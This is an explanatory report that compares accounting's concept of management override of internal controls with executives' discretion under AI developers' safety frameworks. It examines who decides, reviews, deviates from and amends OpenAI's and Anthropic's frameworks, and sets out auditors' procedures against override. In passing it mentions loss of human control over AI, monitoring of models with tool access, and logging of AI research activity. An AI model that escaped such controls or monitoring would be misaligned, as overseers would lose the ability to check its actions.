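# Management override as a limit of internal control and of AI safety frameworks

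## Internal control, management override and AI safety frameworks

Management override happens when the executives responsible for an organisation's controls set those controls aside for improper ends. Accountants and auditors use the term for a risk that good design can reduce but not remove. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI systems have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they will test a model for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Each developer writes, applies and revises its own framework, so its leaders have much the same relationship to the framework as a finance director has to a company's accounting controls.

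### Internal control and its five components

Internal control covers the everyday checks an organisation uses to try to meet its objectives, such as a second signature on a large payment, a monthly comparison of spending with the budget, or a board committee that questions the accounts. The common standard in the United States comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five professional associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), a revision of its 1992 framework, defines internal control as a process that the board, managers and staff carry out to gain reasonable assurance about three kinds of objective: running operations well, reporting reliably and complying with the law. The reporting can be non-financial and the organisation can be of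 any type, so a procedure for testing an AI model before release fits the definition just as a procedure for paying invoices does.

The framework has five components:

- The control environment consists of the standards, structures and values on which the rest depends, including the example that directors and senior managers set (the "tone at the top").
- Risk assessment is the work of identifying what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, and weighing it against the risk the organisation will tolerate.
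- Control activities are the specific checks, such as approvals, reconciliations and the division of a task between several people.
- Information and communication covers how staff get the facts they need and how news of a problem travels up, down and across the organisation.
- Monitoring activities are the continuous or periodic reviews of whether all the components are in place and working.

COSO explains the five components through seventeen principles, two of which bear directly on override. It expects the board to be independent of management and to oversee internal control, and it expects the organisation to consider the potential for fraud when it assesses risks. A system is effective only if all five components are present, function and work together, so it cannot be judged effective if it has even one major deficiency.

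Much of this is a legal duty for American public companies. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the Center for Audit Quality, a policy body close to the audit profession, traces the duty to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which requires public companies to maintain internal accounting controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added requirements that management at most public companies assess the controls each year and that, at most large ones, the company's independent auditor audit them. Federal agencies follow the "Green Book", which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) adapted from COSO's principles. The current edition, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), took effect with fiscal year 2026.

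### Entity-level and process-level controls

Process-level controls govern one activity. The Center for Audit Quality gives the example of a company requiring staff to match a delivery receipt with the supplier's invoice before anyone pays the bill. Its examples of entity-level controls, which work across the whole organisation, are an audit committee's oversight of financial reporting and a chief financial officer's review of the gap between monthly budget and actual spending.

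Process-level controls tend to be precise, while many entity-level controls work only indirectly. An honest tone at the top makes misstatements less likely but will not catch a particular wrong invoice. But entity-level controls matter more against override. A receipt-matching rule constrains the clerk who pays the bill but does little to constrain a finance director who can tell the clerk to pay anyway. A check on the director has to come from outside the director's authority. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US public companies, accordingly includes "controls over management override" among the entity-level controls in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal control.

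The same standard distinguishes a control's design effectiveness from its operating effectiveness. A control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect a material error or fraud when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed. GAO's version of this second test covers when, how consistently and by whom the control was applied during the period under review. An override can defeat a control's operation without changing its design, so someone who reads only the written procedure will not see it.

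### Why the assurance is only reasonable

Internal control offers reasonable assurance, never absolute assurance. US securities law sets the bar for "reasonable" at the level of confidence that careful officials would want when managing business of their own. Part of the gap is plain economics, since companies weigh the cost of a further check against its benefit. The rest comes from limitations that COSO regards as inherent in any system, however good:

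- the organisation may have set unsuitable objectives in the first place;
- human judgement can be faulty or biased;
- people make errors, and controls break down as a result;
- management can override the controls;
- managers, staff or outsiders can get round the controls by colluding;
- events beyond the organisation's control can intervene.

COSO warns against reading too much into the list. Reasonable assurance does not mean that internal control often fails, because controls overlap and most people's daily work already serves the organisation's objectives. But COSO also says that internal control is "not a panacea".

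Override is a different kind of problem from error and collusion, which are listed beside it. The usual remedy for error is to have a second person check the work, since a mistake is less likely to get past two people than one. Dividing a task between people, which accountants call segregation of duties, also makes dishonesty harder. If one employee guards the supply room and another keeps the inventory records, a thief needs an accomplice. Both remedies work by adding a person, but in a case of override that person is often a subordinate of the manager whose conduct is in question, and may take an instruction to skip the check as a legitimate order.

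The deeper difficulty is that the people best placed to override internal control also shape and assess it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that a company's principal executive and financial officers design or supervise. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, management also assesses each year whether the process works. According to GAO, segregation of duties helps but cannot absolutely prevent override, because two or more employees may act together. Auditing standards treat override as a risk at every company.

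The board is the natural remaining check on management, but COSO places the process for choosing and evaluating board members outside internal control. If that process is weak, the board may be unable to oversee management properly, and no control inside the system will correct the problem.

### Override and intervention

COSO distinguishes management override from management intervention. Management override is overruling prescribed policies or procedures "for illegitimate purposes", with the intent of personal gain or of making the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. The motives COSO lists include meeting an unrealistic budget, raising the company's value before a share sale, reaching a bonus target and hiding a failure to comply with the law. Management intervention is departing from prescribed controls for legitimate purposes. COSO considers it necessary to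 provide for intervention because no process can anticipate every risk and condition, and following a rule blindly may be a bad way to handle an unusual event.

| | Management override | Management intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Illegitimate: personal gain, or a flattering picture of performance or compliance | Legitimate: dealing with non-recurring or non-standard events |
| Openness | Intent to cover up | Generally overt |
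| Documentation | Usually none | Generally subject to policies and procedures |
| Disclosure | Usually none | To appropriate personnel, where no set procedure governs the departure |

The receipt-matching rule might require intervention if a flood destroys a warehouse's delivery receipts while suppliers are waiting to be paid. The finance director could approve payment based on the drivers' logs, record the reason and inform the audit committee. It would be override if the director, with the quarter ending below target, told a clerk to record a sale for goods that never left the building, supplied a false invoice and told nobody else.

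Purpose is the only one of the four features in the table that is part of the definition. COSO qualifies the others with "generally" and "usually". A missing record is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof, since an honest manager may forget to file a note. A dishonest manager may also file a plausible one.

### What an AI safety framework is

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes these frameworks as risk management policies that set out how a company intends to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose systems) at an acceptable level. The frameworks mostly address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the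 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

Most frameworks have the same parts. Thresholds describe a level of capability at which a model would be dangerous without further protection. Evaluations test whether a model is near a threshold. Safeguards are the measures required when a model crosses a threshold, such as tighter security around its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy), filters on its use or a halt to release. Governance covers who decides and, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds, who verifies how the work is done.

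The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the combination of thresholds, evaluations and safeguards "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, then the developer will add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared their policies. All twelve policies described some form of accountability, and nine set capability thresholds. All twelve also provided for their own revision,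 while eight gave conditions for halting development.

Developers write and revise their own safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but each developer describes its own approach to setting thresholds. Developers can also add or remove categories of risk when they revise a framework. Anthropic left its threshold for cyberattack capability undecided in version 2.2 of its policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0 in February 2026, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) record in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

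The accountants' two tests apply fairly directly to AI safety frameworks. Alaga and colleagues ask whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it, which is close to design effectiveness. They separately ask whether the company will adhere to it, which corresponds to operating effectiveness. A company could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Limits of the comparison

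COSO's term "override" implies an illegitimate purpose and, usually, concealment. Much of the freedom that AI executives have is different because the safety framework openly grants it. A framework may let a named officer interpret a requirement, or let the company proceed if its own leaders judge that certain conditions are met. An executive who uses such a clause in good faith breaks no rule and hides nothing. COSO's term "intervention" does not quite fit either, because it covers unusual cases, while a standing power to decide can apply to every release. "Leadership discretion" is a neutral term for any power of executives to decide how, or whether, a written commitment applies. Calling a particular use of that power an override requires evidence about its purpose.

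The other gap in AI safety frameworks is the lack of an outside standard. Auditors can compare a company's financial statements with generally accepted accounting principles, which the company did not write. The comparison takes judgement, because estimates such as the allowance for bad loans have a range of acceptable answers and auditors must decide whether an error is material. But recording an invented sale breaks the rules no matter who approved it.

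AI risk has no equivalent body of rules. Alaga and colleagues found no universal standard for an "acceptable" level of risk, so each developer sets its own. Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, while California's law sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and that there are no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks.

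Thresholds that look alike can also measure different things. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's on the additional harm to expect from it, so one model could cross the first and not the second. They then tried to put both on a common scale by estimating expected annual harm for each type of attack:

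expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm attributable to AI is the expected harm with AI assistance minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. The researchers applied this method to cyber risk, but they used illustrative values they chose themselves and a baseline of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They judged the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical estimate. They had more success with automated AI research, where they replaced expected harm with a threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress. A common measure may therefore be possible in some areas, but developers have not agreed on one.

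The comparison with accounting is therefore stronger for procedure than for outcomes. The Center for Audit Quality notes that even where accounting depends on judgement, controls can govern how managers reach a figure. An outsider with access to a developer's records could likewise check whether staff ran the required evaluations, the right people made the decision and they recorded any departure from the framework. It would be harder to judge whether they accepted too much risk, because the only written standard may be the developer's own.

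## Where leaders hold discretion in current AI safety frameworks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are detailed enough to show which decisions stay with executives. A leader who wants to depart from a written commitment can waive it in a particular case, interpret it narrowly, amend it or bypass the prescribed process. Leaders can also influence the outcome earlier by deciding that the framework does not cover a model or by choosing who reviews the model. The texts grant some of these powers explicitly, while others exist only because the texts leave something undefined.

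Each developer writes its own clauses, so these two frameworks don't show how much discretion leaders have at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

### The versions in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

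OpenAI has announced a successor to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework but does not appear to have published one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release two days later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working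 on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include a new edition of the Model Spec, the company's document on how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework gives little detail about Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level but did not commit to doing so. The framework does require the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. However, it does not define that standard or name anyone who must approve one, so OpenAI's leaders can end the halt by writing the standard themselves.

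OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines those risks as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower threshold, close to the one in California's law.

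Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, dropped the company's commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The policy, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. Instead of setting fixed lists of controls for future models, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in which it assesses whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Leaders therefore make more of the decisions by judgement and have fewer fixed requirements to waive.

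### The final decision

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That one person makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's CEO decides with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from several functions. The SAG first receives a Capabilities Report with the model's test results. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also receives a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and how well they work. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI states in the framework's introduction that its leadership can approve or reject these recommendations.

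Appendix B also states that leadership, including the CEO, can make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster". This prevents the SAG from blocking a decision by never finishing its review, but the clause applies even when the SAG has not delayed anything, and the CEO does not have to give a reason. A CEO could therefore bypass the normal process without breaching the framework. The power is not needed for emergencies, because a separate fast-track clause lets the SAG handle a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

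Skipping the SAG could also leave less on record. OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning, and staff may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. If the SAG takes no part, there may be no recommendation to summarise. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision, whether or not the SAG was involved, but it does not promise to disclose that the CEO rejected the SAG's advice or decided without it.

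The board ranks above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or mandate a different course "where necessary". This is the framework's only power to overrule the CEO, and it applies only after the CEO has decided. The CEO can release a model, even one at the Critical level, without the board's prior consent.

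At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Before they decide, subject-matter experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the CEO and RSO receive both the report and the feedback. They must then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects some of the board's members.

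How much the RSO's signature adds to the CEO's depends on the RSO's independence. Anthropic does not specify in the policy who can appoint or remove the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the CEO disagree. If the RSO answers to the CEO, the arrangement has the weakness that accountants find in any check by a subordinate. The policy also gives the board and the LTBT no express power to reverse an ordinary decision, although a board may have that power from other sources. However, both bodies receive the internal critics' comments along with the report, so the CEO and RSO cannot pass on only their own conclusions.

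These steps also leave a gap in timing because they apply to Risk Reports, which do not accompany each new model. If Anthropic releases a model between reports and determines that it is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. The RSO's duties include approving the relevant deployment decisions, but the duty to notify the board and the LTBT does not expressly cover these analyses.

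Anthropic treats its CEO as a possible source of danger in one passage. For AI that can automate research, its recommendations to the industry include controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round internal rules on using the company's models. The passage covers misuse of the models, not decisions under the policy, and Anthropic does not commit itself to following the recommendation. At that level of capability, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development activities and have AI analyse the logs for problems, including concerning behaviour by insiders.

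### Choosing the reviewers

OpenAI's CEO, or the CEO's designee, appoints every member of the SAG and its chair. The chair position rotates, and whoever holds it makes any final decision the SAG needs to make. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI presents this as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives, but it also means a member who has given unwelcome advice needs the CEO's approval within a year to stay.

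Outside review at OpenAI is mostly optional. The company will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if this is "available and feasible". It applies a similar condition to outside tests of safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion, which it then considers alongside other evidence.

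Anthropic's leaders have less control over the choice of external reviewers for their Risk Reports. The company selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and obtain the LTBT's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But they cannot block a decision, and they receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and LTBT, by which time the CEO and RSO have normally approved it.

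Anthropic must commission such a review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted", or when the LTBT asks for one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT judges that it is, which spreads power more widely than most clauses in the policy do. A separate third-party review checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The policy sets no independence criteria for that reviewer and does not require the LTBT to approve the choice.

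### Scope and interpretation

A framework constrains decisions only about the models it covers. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it includes significant AI agents for internal use only if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The framework also covers incremental updates if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount.

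When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision, one of the few that OpenAI leaves to the group. Yet Appendix B gives all final decisions to the CEO without mentioning an exception, and the framework does not reconcile the two clauses. The conflict may make little practical difference, since the CEO appoints the chair who settles the SAG's decisions.

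The next judgement is whether a covered model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, which limits later argument about the results. But the determination also reflects "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This judgement can favour caution. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

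The broadest term is in the rule on safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a High model is deployed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, promised stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice. The framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. But they choose both for the particular deployment, the examples in the appendix are not a checklist, and the framework sets no overall level of risk that counts as sufficiently low.

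Anthropic assigns interpretation of its policy to a named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This makes it clear whom to hold responsible, but the same person proposes changes to the policy, approves deployment decisions and receives reports of possible noncompliance. Anthropic partly separates the last duty from the RSO by letting staff also report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and by requiring that complaints about the RSO reach at least one board member.

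The RSO has much to interpret. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without adopting a statutory threshold. It also decides which internal models a Risk Report must cover by determining whether their risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Only the internal models it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research must always be covered.

The most consequential definition is that of a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, a normal year brings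 a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain, and a year at double pace brings a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

Even with that arithmetic, someone must estimate how fast AI would have advanced otherwise and how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Version 3.4 settled one dispute over the second way of crossing the threshold by specifying that a model does not cross that way if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The decision about whether a model has crossed helps determine whether Anthropic must seek outside review of a heavily redacted report, and whether its commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations apply.

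### Waivers and deviations

Neither company has a clause called a waiver, but both have provisions that can serve as one.

At OpenAI, the CEO can accept residual risk. Suppose the SAG finds that a High model's safeguards do not sufficiently minimise the risk, and the CEO releases the model anyway. This could mean that OpenAI has broken its rule against deploying a High model before its safeguards are sufficient, or that the CEO has made the final judgement on sufficiency, as Appendix B allows, and found the safeguards good enough. OpenAI does not state which reading is right, so a leader could present a waiver of the rule as an ordinary decision.

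OpenAI's legal document is stricter about justification. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company will not deploy the model without further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Someone reviewing the decision later could check whether those conditions had occurred. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and the document refers back to Appendix B for details of who approves deployments.

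Anthropic openly allows itself to deviate from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, but says it will "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. It "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not cover temporary deviations. The clause resembles a procedure for what COSO calls management intervention, since it calls for a record and disclosure, but it does not require anyone to approve deviations in advance.

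Public disclosure of a deviation could take about seven months. Reports can be six months apart, and each can have a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so a deviation just after one coverage date might not appear until the next report. Staff and directors might learn of it sooner, but the clause does not require that.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's goals for improving security, alignment and safeguards, is even less binding. The company calls these public goals, not hard commitments, so it can miss one without a waiver. It says it will report missed goals and "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

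Leaders can also add requirements without amending a framework. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra ran with access to tools, and stronger isolation for code written by its models. Both measures were stricter than anything specific in the Preparedness Framework. However, if a rule exists only in a blog post or an internal instruction, the company can withdraw it without following the framework's procedure for changes.

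### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or justify going ahead, by pointing to risk that other developers already create. OpenAI's is section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area of capability, but only under three conditions:

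- it assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The second condition is the easiest for an outsider to check. The third sets a minimum that depends on the other developer's safeguards, so a very careless competitor would leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its own. The first depends on how much risk OpenAI would add to a world that has already become more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1 percent to 2 percent. If a competitor's unprotected model has already raised the chance to 5 percent, many attackers will use that model anyway, and the same weakening might raise it only to 5.2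 percent. The framework gives no number for what counts as a meaningful increase.

Section 4.3 requires no special approval from the board, so the decision goes to the CEO by the usual route. The same reasoning can also affect an ordinary release less visibly, because OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors the SAG considers when assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that assessment. The SAG could therefore find a safeguard sufficient partly because competitors are less careful, and OpenAI might treat this as a normal finding that needs no public acknowledgement.

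Anthropic's framework lets the company justify going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, even if it determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry. In that case, its Risk Report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what the company has done to alert the public and press for regulation. If marginal-risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the report.

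This is the strongest restriction on executives in either framework, because it denies them the final decision on the argument before the company can rely on it. But it applies only if the analysis has played a "major" role, and Anthropic does not define "major" or say who decides whether the role qualifies. The CEO and RSO, who approve the reports, would presumably decide first. They would have to share the report and the internal criticism with the board and LTBT regardless, so either body could object that the company had misclassified its argument.

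Competitors' positions can also make some of the policy's commitments stricter. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level of capability can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. Both commitments depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement.

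### Amendment

Amending a framework is the most complete way for a leader to escape a commitment, because a leader who complies with the new text doesn't have to justify departing from the old one. Amendment procedures differ sharply between frameworks.

The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the CEO then makes the final decision under the standard decision-making process. The person the framework is supposed to constrain can therefore rewrite it, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year but sets no deadline for publishing changes.

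The Frontier Governance Framework has a fuller procedure. The SAG, executive leadership or any of five named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose an update. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are needed. Material updates go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the European code, "for oversight". The company must publish the changes, and its justification for material ones, in a changelog within 30 days. OpenAI calls this an "update and approval process", but the text does not identify who approves updates. It also does not define "material" or require the two bodies to see a change before it takes effect.

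At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Board approval puts the decision outside management, which neither of OpenAI's procedures clearly does. Management still controls what reaches the board, because the policy gives neither the board nor the trust a way to propose changes. The trust must be consulted but has no veto. It therefore has more formal power over a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk than over changes to the clause that grants it that power.

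Amendments have been frequent even though the board must approve them. The version history from Anthropic (2026), together with the July changelog, shows nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some moved authority away from executives. Version 3.2, for example, let the LTBT request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others moved authority toward executives or reduced what staff could see. Version 2.0 ended a requirement for the board to approve tests in advance, and version 3.4 cut the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Because each change is public, outsiders can follow amendments more easily than narrow readings of the framework or undisclosed deviations from it.

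| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CEO or a designee, with or without the SAG's advice | Refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework | The CEO and RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can reverse a decision | The board, "where necessary" | No separate power stated | No one named; the board and LTBT can withhold approval in major marginal-risk cases |
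| Who must be told | The SSC has visibility into processes and can require reports; the public receives results and reasoning for major deployments | The SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland, about material updates; the public, through a changelog within 30 days | The board and LTBT, promptly after approval; at least 200 employees, without redactions; the public, with redactions |
| Who can amend | The CEO or a designee, after a SAG recommendation; the board may reverse | The legal department oversees the process; no final approver named | The board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO and in consultation with the LTBT |

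## The auditors' view: assume that executives can override any control

Tighter clauses alone would not satisfy an auditor, because an executive with no written power to depart from a rule may still be able to tell staff to ignore it. When auditors plan their work, they assume this can happen at any organisation, including one whose managers have never given cause for concern.

### Why a clean record does not remove the risk

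The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, made this argument to companies' audit committees in guidance published in 2005 and revised in 2016. *Management override of internal controls* (2005) calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention" in its subtitle. The AICPA concluded that every entity, including listed companies, private firms, charities and government bodies, faces the risk because managers design and run the controls. It recommended six actions to audit committees.

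The PCAOB applies the same reasoning in *AS 2401*, its standard on fraud for audits of US public companies. It writes that management has a "unique ability to perpetrate fraud" because management can often manipulate the accounting records itself, order employees to do so or ask for their help. The controls may appear to be working while this happens.

Auditors must keep the possibility of fraud in mind whatever their past experience with a company and whatever they believe about its managers' honesty. One reason is that a well-hidden override also leaves a clean record. Another is that circumstances change. The PCAOB lists three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to justify the act to themselves. Executives nearly always have the opportunity, but the pressure on them varies, so ten honest years in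 a growing market are weak evidence of how the same managers will act when they are about to miss a forecast.

Fraud also does not require an elaborate plan. According to the PCAOB, managers may see a misstatement as an aggressive but defensible reading of a complex rule, or as a temporary one that they will correct when business improves. Even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure.

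Assuming that executives can override any control is different from presuming that they are guilty. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and to insist on persuasive evidence either way.

### What it means to treat override as a significant risk

Auditors normally adjust their work to the risks they find. If a company's payroll is simple and has caused no trouble, they can test it lightly. For most parts of the accounts, the auditor judges whether a risk is a "significant risk", meaning one that needs special attention.

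Auditors must treat management override as a risk of material misstatement due to fraud, whatever their own assessment, and must treat every such risk as significant. The rule is clearest in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards more than 130 jurisdictions use. The IAASB requires this because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways.

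The auditor must then identify the controls that address the risk, evaluate their design and determine whether the company has put them in place. Even if the auditor finds that the controls are good, the auditor must also carry out three procedures aimed at override and consider whether others are needed. For example, the PCAOB says that even where controls over journal entries work well, the auditor should still select individual entries and examine the evidence for them. Otherwise, the auditor would be relying on controls that management might have overridden.

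Even so, the IAASB acknowledges that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees. The three procedures reduce that risk but do not eliminate it.

### The three required procedures

Auditors test journal entries, which record changes in a company's accounts. Most entries come from routine business, such as sales and payroll, and pass through the usual checks. But finance staff also make entries by hand, especially when closing the books at the end of a quarter. A manager who needs to report another $5 million of profit can have someone add a false entry then.

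Auditors begin by learning how entries reach the ledger, who can make them and who must approve them. They ask the staff involved whether they have noticed anything unusual. They then select entries and examine the supporting evidence, concentrating on the end of the period but considering the rest of the year too. The PCAOB lists features that fraudulent entries often have:

- they affect accounts that are unrelated, unusual or seldom used;
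- the person who made them does not normally make entries;
- they appear at or after the end of the period, with little or no explanation;
- they lack account numbers;
- they contain round numbers or repeatedly end in the same digits.

The search also covers changes that never enter the ledger, such as adjustments that head office makes when it combines the accounts of its subsidiaries. The company's ordinary controls may not apply to these changes.

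**Reviewing estimates for bias.** A manager can also raise profit without a false entry by choosing a favorable estimate. Suppose a bank predicts $40 million of loan losses and loses $55 million, then predicts $45 million the next year and loses $60 million. One miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the direction that raises profit suggest bias. Auditors look for this pattern by comparing last year's estimates with what happened. The comparison is evidence about this year's estimates, but because it relies on hindsight, it does not prove that last year's were unreasonable when managers made them.

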